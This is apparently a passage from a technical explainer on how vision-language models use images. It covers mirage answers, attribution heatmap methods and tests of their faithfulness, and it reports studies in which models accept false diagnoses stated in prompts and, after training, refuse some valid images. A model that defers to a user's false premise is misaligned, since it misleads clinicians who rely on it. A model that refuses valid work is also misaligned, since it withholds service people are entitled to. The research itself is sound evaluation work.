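These experiments don't show that the models ignore the images they receive. A doctor who hears that a patient has a fever and a cough may correctly guess pneumonia before seeing the X-ray, and may still read the X-ray carefully. Similarly, a model may be able to reach an answer from either the text or the image alone, so removing the image doesn't show whether the model uses it when both are available. Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

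Their data contain good evidence that models' answers do depend on the image. To make fairer benchmarks, they discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1 had therefore answered none of the remaining questions correctly without images. With images, it answered 67.1% of them correctly on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, 41.1% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 15.4% on MicroVQA. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the models' answers vary from run to run. The 15.4% is below the 20% that random choice among five options would give, but luck cannot explain 67.1%. The discarded questions are not all faulty, because if three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right about 49% of the time.

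Ahmed and colleagues provide a second kind of evidence. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, such as a different radiograph, or a wrong image of another kind. It answered as though the image fitted the question in 74%, 38% and 24% of cases. A model that ignored its visual input would behave the same way in all three, so the content of the image clearly affected this one. The 38% is still worrying, because another patient's film is a realistic error in a hospital. (The automated judge flagged too many mirages when the researchers compared it with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower.)

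It is harder to tell whether a model given the right image sometimes answers from the text anyway. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. They asked each question with and without its image, in several paraphrases. They labeled the response with the image mirage-like if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model responded without the image that it could not answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish the two groups. On VQA-RAD, a linear probe reached 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen in one part of the network, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%.

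The probes did less well on benchmarks with more informative questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that this is because mirages have two causes. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording and forms no picture. In the other, a spurious image, it builds false visual content internally and answers from that. To measure how much the wording helps, they define the prior harnessing index,

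log P(a* | Q) − log P(a* | "What is the answer?"),

where a* is the correct answer and the model receives no image. For Ovis the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question made the right answer considerably more probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so reading the question made it less probable. Yet mirage-like responses were common on VQA-RAD too, and there they went with a low index. This pattern fits the idea that something other than the text alone produces them.

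If textual bias and spurious images are both real causes, removing giveaways from benchmarks and training data would address only the first. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction a hypothesis, and their labels give reason to keep treating it as one. A model that reads a film correctly but could also have guessed the finding would give matching answers with and without the image, and so be labeled mirage-like. Their best probes, which were up to 98% accurate, used the difference between activations with and without the image. But the response without the image helped determine the label, so these probes may largely be detecting whether the model declined to answer when it had no image. To show that a model answered from a spurious image, researchers would have to alter the suspected activations and see the answer change.

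### Results from late 2026

Newer models than those in most of these studies also depend on images but don't reliably notice when one is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 points on average, from about 35% to 21%. Without the images, the models pointed out that evidence was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of responses. The prompt asked for an answer and the scoring counted refusals as errors, so this figure may understate how often the models could recognize that evidence was missing. When the images were present, Han and colleagues attributed 21.5% of the median model's errors, and 22.2% of GPT-6 Astra's, mainly to prior knowledge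 overriding what the image showed.

Whether a model declines to answer depends on the model and the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models never declined a question whose images were missing. A fourth, Gemma 4 31B, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting objects. Models did better on the satellite-image tasks in *EarthRecord* (2026). When the available evidence could not settle a question, GPT-6 Astra said so in all 36 runs, and nine other models did so in at least 30. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on a separate set of recognition questions, and 95% of those abstentions were not useful because it had not opened an image.

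Training can make models refuse more often when an image is blank or wrong, but it can also make them refuse more valid images. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones, where the correct response to the last three was to refuse. The share of blank and wrong images that models treated as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, the rate for blank images dropped to almost zero, but the rate for wrong images of the same kind only fell from 38% to 24%. Refusals on valid images rose from 3% to an average of 15%, and ranged from 4% to 25% across runs that differed only in their random starting point.

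Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, used a similar idea to train Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans. They developed it on nearly a million examinations from one health system. Early versions tended to agree with whatever the user assumed, so the researchers paired questions written for one patient's scan with another patient's scan and trained the model to correct the resulting false assumptions.

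They tested the result by keeping the scan fixed and changing the text. If the model's answer agrees with a false statement in the prompt and contradicts the scan, the model has relied more on the text than on the image. The comparison model was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from March 2026.

| Test | What the prompt contained | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 normal scans | Neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
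| 320 normal scans | False claim of disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| 320 normal scans | False claim of disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| 246 scans with a tumor or stroke | Correct diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| 246 scans with a tumor or stroke | Wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

Each percentage is the share of responses that matched the scan. GPT-5.4's 99.6% is weak evidence that it reads the scans, because a model that merely repeated the diagnosis in the prompt would score 100%. That model would score 0% when the diagnosis was wrong, whereas GPT-5.4 scored 44.5%, so the scan outweighed the prompt in almost half of those cases. Neuro-VL's answers were much more stable, and because its tests included both normal and abnormal scans, it cannot have succeeded by always calling a scan normal or always contradicting the user. This is good evidence that its answers depend on the scan and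 that training can strengthen this dependence. But the false-premise tests resemble its training examples, and all of the tests included a scan, so they don't show what it would do if the scan were missing.

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) combined tests of this kind for 16 models on 300 medical cases. It put false premises in the questions and covered the part of the image that radiologists had marked as relevant. A radiologist who had not helped to build the test accepted 5.8% of the false premises and scored 83.3 out of 100 overall. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 69.2 overall. The models ranked differently on accuracy, on rejecting false premises and on using the marked region. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depended most on the marked region. It was 49.5 points more accurate when it saw only that region than when only that region was hidden.

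## How the regions behind an answer are computed

Jiang and colleagues could cover the relevant part of each image because radiologists had already marked it. An attribution method, which produces a heatmap's scores, has to find such regions without those marks. Researchers compute the scores in four main ways: from attention weights, from gradients or activations inside the model, by optimizing a mask over the image, and by searching through combinations of regions. The last two alter the image and measure how the answer's probability changes, so they are more direct tests of whether the answer depends on a region than the first two, which use the unaltered image.

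### Attention maps

When a model writes a word, each visual token has a weight that sets how much it contributes to the mixture at that position. An attention map colors each image patch by the weight of its token. Every layer has several heads, each of which computes its own set of weights, so a single word can have hundreds of maps. *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), a tool for inspecting models, lets the user choose the layer and the head. The user needs access to the model's internals but only one run of the model.

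An attention map explains an answer only if each token corresponds to a place in the image and a large weight means a large influence. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) points out that tokens do correspond to places in models such as LLaVA, an open model whose connector passes on every patch. Other connectors condense the image into abstract tokens, which are hard to trace back to patches. MedGemma's tokens also correspond to places, although each may contain some information from elsewhere in the film.

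Image tokens can also have large weights but little influence. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B that had high weights but were unrelated to the current word. The same patches received high weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Their vectors had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the vector for the marker that opens every sequence, which also receives large weights although it means almost nothing. The model performed about as well when the researchers removed these tokens, because they add little to the mixture despite their large weights. Attention still matters, since moving the surplus weight to other image tokens improved performance on a range of tasks.

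A map for the final answer can also miss evidence that reached it through earlier words. Suppose a model writes that there is a thin line at the lung's edge and then concludes "yes". The "yes" may draw mainly on the word "line", which in turn drew on the image. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, follow such paths with a method called VTRACE. They compute a matrix W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the direct contribution of token i to a later token j, based on both the attention weight and the vector. They then add up paths of every length:

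R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (1 − γW)⁻¹ − 1,

where 1 is the identity matrix and γ sets how much longer paths count. If a patch contributes 0.05 to "yes" directly and 0.5 to "line", and "line" contributes 0.6 to "yes", then with γ = 1 the patch's total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. In one photograph, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest single path and 2nd when all paths counted.

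Yuan and colleagues also found that words and punctuation in the prompt tend to outrank image patches when a method scores them together. To correct this, they measure how much the log probability of the response falls when they mask all the image tokens (D_image), all the prompt's text (D_text) or both (D_both). The image's share of the credit is

½(D_image + D_both − D_text),

which is the average of its effect when the text is present and its effect when the text is already gone. They then rescale the patches' scores to match this share. This improves the balance between image and text but doesn't change which patches rank highest.

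### Gradient and activation maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used gradient method for convolutional networks, which process an image as a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid, 14 by 14 in some of their networks, that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. For an output score y, such as the score for "dog", and feature maps A¹, A² and so on, Grad-CAM computes

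αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all positions, and heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏ is the rate at which the score rises as feature k gets stronger. The heatmap is therefore bright where features that raise the score are strong. It is zero in places that count against the answer, so a heatmap for "Yes" does not show the evidence for "No".

Grad-CAM requires access to the model's feature maps and gradients, and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to classifiers and early question-answering models. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps closely resembled those made by covering one patch at a time, but took a tiny fraction of the computation. The method works to the extent that the feature maps keep the layout of the image and the effect of a tiny change to a feature predicts the effect of removing it. The prediction can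 fail when the score has leveled off, because weakening a feature slightly may then leave the score unchanged even if removing the feature would change it a lot.

In current vision-language models, Grad-CAM reduces to something simpler. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, note that the model multiplies its final vectors by a fixed set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, so the gradient at that point is just those weights. The heatmap for a word t becomes

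Aₜ = max(0, Fwₜ),

where F contains the final vectors at the image positions and wₜ the weights for the word. Li and colleagues found that earlier words interfere with these maps. When a model mentioned a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Their Token Activation Map subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words, giving more weight to words related to the current one. It then removes isolated specks with a filter based on the middle values in each 3-by-3 window. The method needs the final vectors and word weights, but not gradients or attention weights.

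Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", although it involves no change to the image. A more basic reason for doubt is that Fwₜ is the score the word would get if the model wrote its next token at the patch's position, but the model writes from the last position in the text. The final vectors at the image positions are not used in that step, so a patch can have a high score for "fork" without having influenced the word.

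The researchers tested how well the maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects mentioned in a caption. The overlap was 27.4% with their method and 21.2% without their corrections. They present this as a test of plausibility and argue that the usual tests of faithfulness are invalid for these models because altering the image changes the text the model generates. But mask optimization and region search avoid this problem by keeping the original answer and computing its probability given the altered image.

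### Mask optimization

Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++, a mask method for classifiers, to answers of any length. They first find the words that depend on the image. For each token they compute a log-likelihood ratio,

LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; I, Q) − log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; Ĩ, Q),

where Ĩ is a fully blurred copy of the image. Consider an invented X-ray with a lesion and a printed marker in the corner. If P("Yes") is 0.90 for the sharp film and 0.40 for the blurred one, the ratio is ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.81. The ratio for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens.

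The researchers keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and define a score f as the sum of those tokens' log probabilities. This prevents words such as "was" and "by" from affecting the heatmap. Their rule always leaves out the first token, since it often determines only the sentence's structure. In a reply to a yes-or-no question, however, the first token is the answer, so anyone using the method on the pneumothorax question would have to change the rule.

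Before making any heatmaps, Xing and colleagues used the ratio to measure how much three open models depended on the image. One test set, MMVP, has 300 questions about images that a common image encoder fails to tell apart. Blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on 25.3% of these questions, and by 30% to 70% on another 16.3%. For Cambrian, which has several image encoders, the shares were 3.3% and 7.3%. A 30% fall corresponds to a ratio of 0.36, so about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers depended little on anything that blurring removes. They may still have depended on colors and rough layout, which blurring leaves partly visible. The results also varied with the questions. On MMStar, whose questions most models cannot answer without the image, the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer fell by less than 30% on 7.5% of questions.

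The researchers then kept only the questions on which every model clearly depended on the image. These made up 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of a third benchmark, CV-Bench. The filter is sensible, but it means that their heatmap results cover less than half of each benchmark.

The heatmap itself is a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Blurring the masked part of the image gives I_out = (1 − m)I + mĨ, and blurring everything else gives I_in = mI + (1 − m)Ĩ. The software adjusts the mask step by step to minimize

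f(I_out) − f(I_in) + g(m).

Blurring the pixels that a good mask covers makes the answer improbable, while keeping only those pixels sharp makes it probable. The penalty g(m) favors small, smooth masks. It also includes a term that fades during the optimization, which helps keep the software from settling on a poor solution early.

To see what this does, suppose the model gives these probabilities for the invented film when only some parts are sharp:

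| Sharp parts of the film | P("Yes") |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Everything except the lesion | 0.85 |
| Everything except the marker | 0.50 |
| Lesion and marker only | 0.88 |
| Lesion only | 0.55 |
| Marker only | 0.80 |
| Everything except the lesion and marker | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 0.40 |

If we count the "Yes" token and ignore the penalty, a mask over the lesion has a value of ln 0.85 − ln 0.55 = 0.44, and a mask over the marker has a value of ln 0.50 − ln 0.80 = −0.47. The optimization minimizes this value, so it favors the marker, which the model mainly relies on. A mask over both has a still lower value of −0.74, so whether the lesion also appears in the heatmap depends on how strongly the penalty discourages large masks, which the researchers choose.

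Mask optimization requires gradients to pass from the answer back to the pixels. For some models, Xing and colleagues had to rewrite the image-cropping software because it blocked gradients. The method otherwise places few constraints on the model's design and works with models that use several encoders or resolutions. It also assumes that the blurred image is neutral. Xing and colleagues found that blurring worked better overall than a blank image or random noise. But on an X-ray, blurring would erase a thin line and leave a large white patch partly visible, so the heatmap might understate the patch's importance.

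### Search over regions

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no gradients. It divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighboring pixels that look alike, and tests sets of them. It uses 64 superpixels as standard, so the average one covers 1.6% of the image, about twice the median area of the outlined pneumothoraces described earlier.

For a set of regions S, EAGLE computes two quantities:

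- Sufficiency = P(answer | only S is visible). Chen and colleagues call this the insight score.
- Necessity = 1 − P(answer | everything except S is visible).

The objective F(S) is the sum of these two quantities. When the answer has several tokens, each quantity is summed over the tokens of interest. In the invented film, the marker ranks first with a score of 0.80 + (1 − 0.50) = 1.30, and the lesion scores 0.55 + (1 − 0.85) = 0.70. A region with no effect would score 0.40 + (1 − 0.90) = 0.50, so the marker is 0.80 above that level and the lesion is 0.20 above it.

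The search is greedy. It starts with the best region, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest F, until it has ranked them all. Here the rest of the film counts as a single third region. Adding the lesion to the marker raises F to 0.88 + (1 − 0.42) = 1.46, whereas adding the rest of the film leaves it at 0.85 + (1 − 0.55) = 1.30. The lesion therefore ranks second, and adding the rest of the film last brings F to 1.50.

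To color the heatmap, EAGLE gives the first region a value of 0. For each later region, it takes the previous region's value and subtracts the size of the change in F that the later region caused. This gives 0 for the marker, −0.16 for the lesion and −0.20 for the rest of the film. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these values become 1, 0.2 and 0. Because of the rescaling, a heatmap can look equally vivid whether the answer depended on the image heavily or hardly at all.

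Chen and colleagues therefore compute a separate influence score, meant to show whether a token depends more on the language prior or on image evidence. They argue that comparing the full image with no image is unreliable, because the probability can rise and then fall as regions appear. Instead, they follow the probability pᵣ as the first r regions in the ranking become visible and compute

influence = Σᵣ (pᵣ − the lowest of these probabilities).

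A high score is supposed to indicate reliance on image evidence, and a low one reliance on the language prior. In our example the probabilities are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, so the score is only 0 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, even though the image raised P("Yes") from 0.40 to 0.90. The score is low because the formula starts with one region already visible and so misses the increase caused by the marker. Starting from the fully blurred film would give 0.40 + 0.48 + 0.50 = 1.38. The paper's pseudocode differs from its formula and subtracts each probability from the highest one, which gives 0.12 here. A low influence score is therefore weak evidence of reliance on the prior when one region is enough to produce the answer. The simpler log ratio, 0.81, describes this case better.

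### When evidence is redundant or works only in combination

Defining region dependence by altering one part of the image causes a problem when the image contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a sign of pneumonia in each lung, and P("Yes") is 0.90 if at least one sign is visible and 0.40 if neither is. Hiding either sign alone changes nothing, so by the definition the answer depends on neither region, yet hiding both lowers its probability by more than half. A tool that hid one region at a time would produce an empty heatmap, even though the answer is based entirely on proper evidence.

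The definition works better for sets of regions. Here, each sign is sufficient by itself, and only the pair is necessary. The question of which region the model relied on therefore has no single correct answer, and a heatmap that highlights only one lung is incomplete.

EAGLE ranks the two signs above every other region. Each sign scores 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 at first, compared with 0.50 for an irrelevant region. Once the search has picked one sign, adding the other raises F to 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. The search needs both sufficiency and necessity, because with sufficiency alone the second sign would add nothing, and with necessity alone neither sign would stand out at first. However, the coloring rule makes the second sign look irrelevant. It gives that sign a value 0.50 below the first, and since no later region changes F, every remaining region gets the same value as the second sign. A doctor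 would see one bright lung, with the other sign the same color as the background.

Mask optimization can find both signs. Without the penalty, its objective falls from 0.81 for an empty mask to 0 for a mask over one sign and −0.81 for a mask over both. Grad-CAM may miss both signs because slightly weakening either one has no effect.

In the opposite case, pieces of evidence count only in combination. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, for example, a model may have to compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest. Suppose P("Yes") is 0.90 when two regions are both visible and 0.40 otherwise. Each region then scores 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00, as in the redundant case. Because the sum is the same whether either region is enough or both are needed, it would be better to report sufficiency and necessity separately. The difference matters to a doctor who thinks the model has misread one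 of the regions, because the answer still has support only in the redundant case.

Greedy search can miss a useful combination of regions if none of them looks useful alone. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches directly for the best set of a fixed size. Its method, TRACE (unrelated to VTRACE), draws random sets of regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next draw. TRACE is not guaranteed to find the best set, since 64 regions form more than 7 million sets of five. In the paper's main experiments, it scored sets by sufficiency alone, so including a second, redundant sign would not raise a set's score.

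Starting the greedy search from TRACE's set improved the results only slightly on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the insertion score, which measures how fast the answer's probability recovers as top-ranked regions reappear, rose from 0.931 to 0.935. Greedy search thus seems adequate when the evidence is a single object. Questions that require comparing parts of an image would be a harder test.

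### Computing cost and access to closed models

Chen and colleagues timed four methods on the same task, explaining one word of a caption by Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | What it needs from the model | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Activation Map | Final vectors and word weights | 4.9 s | 18.8 GB |
| LLaVA-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | 24.5 s | 44.3 GB |
| Mask optimization (iGOS++) | Gradients back to the pixels | 53.1 s | 82.1 GB |
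| EAGLE | Probability of a given answer | 435.6 s | 18.0 GB |

For whole captions, EAGLE took 436.2 seconds and mask optimization took 62.7 seconds. EAGLE is slow because ranking 64 regions means testing 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, each with one run for sufficiency and one for necessity, for a total of 4,160 runs. Gu and colleagues counted between about 4,100 and 4,250 runs in their own greedy searches. Seven minutes is acceptable for investigating a known error but too long for a doctor waiting to read a film, and one machine would need five days to process 1,000 films.

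Some methods are much faster. Gu and colleagues needed 15.8 seconds to find one compact set of regions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without ranking the others. Yuan and colleagues report that tracing a whole response, including its reasoning, typically took 0.26 seconds once the model had written it. Their method is fast because it measures contributions inside the model instead of running the model on thousands of altered images.

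Users of a closed commercial model usually cannot access its internals, so they cannot use attention maps, gradient and activation maps, VTRACE or mask optimization. EAGLE and TRACE can work if the service returns probabilities. For a one-word "Yes", the probability of the first token is enough. For a longer answer, the service must also accept the original answer as input and return the probability of each token in it, so that the user can score the same words with an altered image.

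Some services do not provide log probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), a paper on identifying which model wrote a text, notes that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not. It proposes estimating the probabilities by sampling the next token many times and counting how often each one appears. If a model outputs "Yes" in 85 of 100 runs, the estimate is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.04. At 100 samples per image, a full EAGLE search would take 416,000 requests for one heatmap.

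Testing a particular suspicion takes far fewer runs. For the invented film, 100 runs with the original and 100 with the marker blurred would be enough to detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Reliably detecting the smaller fall from 0.90 to 0.85 when the lesion is blurred would take several hundred runs of each version. If the service always returns the most likely answer, repeated runs add nothing, and the user learns only whether an edit changed the answer. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can instead make the same kind of edit to many images and compare accuracy, as Jiang and colleagues did with closed models.

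*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach for services that return only text. The method trains a substitute model on a closed model's prompts and responses, then uses the substitute to train a small network that estimates which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. Once trained, the network needs no further requests to the closed model. So far the method covers sentences, not image regions, and its accuracy is limited by how well the substitute imitates the closed model.

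## When a heatmap shows what the model really used

Two attribution methods can give different heatmaps for the same answer. In the invented example of an X-ray with a lesion and a printed marker, the model relies mainly on the marker, and region search correctly ranks it first. An attention map of the same X-ray might highlight the lesion instead. A radiologist would probably find the attention map more convincing, but it would not show what the model mainly relied on.

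### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will mistake it for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case.

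They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation proved faithful when it helps users make better decisions. Suppose a program highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the highlighted words look sensible, even though the highlights show nothing about what the model used.

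Jacovi and Goldberg also don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model:

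|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δ is the observed change in the output's score, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the error we are willing to tolerate. The second, validity, is that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Both conditions apply to a chosen set of changes.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a heatmap of the invented film scores each region by how much P("Yes") falls when that region alone is blurred. The marker scores 0.40 and the lesion 0.05. Their sum predicts a fall of 0.45 if both are blurred, which is close to the actual fall of 0.48. For the film with a redundant sign of pneumonia in each lung, such a heatmap correctly predicts no change if one sign is blurred. But it also predicts no change if both are blurred, when P("Yes") actually falls by 0.50.

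Validity is harder to achieve. According to Madsen and colleagues, gradient methods tend to fail on agreement, because the effect of a tiny change need not predict the effect of removal. Methods that blank out parts of the input tend to fail on validity, because the model may respond to how unusual the altered input is. Madsen and colleagues trained their own language model on text with hidden words, so missing words are normal input for it. Most vision-language models have no comparable training with hidden patches, so a strict validity requirement would disqualify nearly every heatmap test for them. Edits that leave an image looking normal, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swap of the markers on two X-rays, come closer to meeting the requirement.

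### Deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two most common tests of agreement. The deletion test removes regions in the heatmap's order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output's probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average probability. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For the invented film, the averages are:

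| Order of regions | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion score | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, lesion, rest | 0.90, 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.555 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.745 |
| Lesion, marker, rest | 0.90, 0.85, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.643 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.683 |

The ranking that puts the marker first wins both tests, as it should, and nobody had to judge which region looked right.

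*AnswerMap* (2026) applied a one-step deletion test to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model. The researchers divided each image into 64 squares, grayed out the eight that a heatmap ranked highest, and counted how many correct answers changed. The questions came from TextVQA, which covers text in photographs, and GQA, which covers everyday scenes.

| How the eight squares were chosen | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
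|---|---|---|
| The method in *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion (graying out one square at a time) | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy, which combines gradients and attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention combined across layers | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

*AnswerMap* shows the model one horizontal or vertical band of the image at a time and asks whether it contains what the question is about. A square's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column. On GQA, removing the squares with the most attention changed no more answers than removing random ones. On TextVQA, it changed about twice as many answers as removing random squares, but far fewer than occlusion did. Blurring the squares instead of graying them out gave almost the same TextVQA results.

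Attention can show much more reliably what a model used if the model was trained to use attention for a specific purpose. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component that selects image regions during reasoning. Hiding the regions this component attended to cut accuracy on one benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. We therefore have to test whether attention is faithful in each model.

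The result of a deletion test can depend heavily on what replaces the deleted regions. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. They painted the patches black, white or the darkest shade in the scan, or used attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the network's computation. These are the deletion scores for a classifier with three possible diagnoses, where lower is better:

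| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest shade | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three heatmaps look no better than random when tested with black patches, but clearly better when tested with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to the unfamiliar look of the painted scans. This is probably only part of the explanation, because their white patches were equally far outside the normal brightness range and still separated the best heatmaps from random. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so the exact figures may not hold for more accurate models.

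Deletion and insertion can also favor different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion starts with the real image and stays close to it at first, whereas insertion starts with a black one.

Another problem is that some methods, such as mask optimization, EAGLE and TRACE, optimize the same quantities that the insertion and deletion tests measure. Researchers then use these tests to compare them with methods that don't. Gu and colleagues regard this direct optimization as an advantage of search methods. It is an advantage if the user wants to know which regions are enough to produce the answer, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the heatmap shows how the model reached its answer from the full image.

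Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built a method that optimizes the insertion score directly. For one ImageNet classifier, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but its heatmaps were scattered fragments. When they applied the method to completely black images, the mask alone produced the requested category in 93% to 100% of attempts in six classifiers. The method was therefore creating patterns that the classifiers recognized instead of finding evidence in the image.

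Another test switched off the internal features that had supported the classifier's original answer. The optimized heatmaps kept 82% of their insertion score, compared with 43% for Grad-CAM. The classifier was therefore using different internal features to reach the same answer.

The optimized heatmaps had a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM's (0.207 against 0.139), so using both tests would have given some warning. EAGLE and TRACE are probably less vulnerable, because they can only show or hide whole regions and so cannot draw fine patterns. This is a guess, since Zhang and McMillan tested only image classifiers.

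### Overlap with expert markings

Other tests compare the heatmap with a region an expert has marked. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside that region. Other measures use the share of the heatmap's total score inside the region, or how much the heatmap and the region overlap. For the invented film, the pointing game would give a hit to the unfaithful map that highlights the lesion but not to the faithful one that highlights the marker.

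The flaw, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, is that the marking shows where the target is, not what the model used. If a classifier relies on the surroundings, an accurate heatmap will get a poor score. A heatmap can also score well by chance. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have long corrected such benchmarks for center bias, since a bright spot in the middle of every image will often land on the subject. Comparing each heatmap with shifted or shuffled markings helps detect these chance matches.

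A heatmap's overlap with expert-defined regions becomes useful once another test has shown that the heatmap is faithful, because the overlap then indicates whether the model used the evidence an expert would use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking both overlap and faithfulness for RISE heatmaps. For faithfulness, it suggests insertion and deletion, or removing the highest-ranked pixels from the images and retraining the model. Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the model, but it also produces a different model from the one that gave the answer, and it would be very expensive for a large vision-language model.

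### Heatmaps of randomized models

A heatmap that stays the same when the model changes cannot explain the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when a classifier's learned parameters are replaced with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new classifier to memorize them.

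Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the image, produced heatmaps that hardly changed when the model's parameters were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a model. Failures were hard to spot by eye. With Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were random, although the ranking of pixels by score, sign included, had lost its correlation with the original almost at once.

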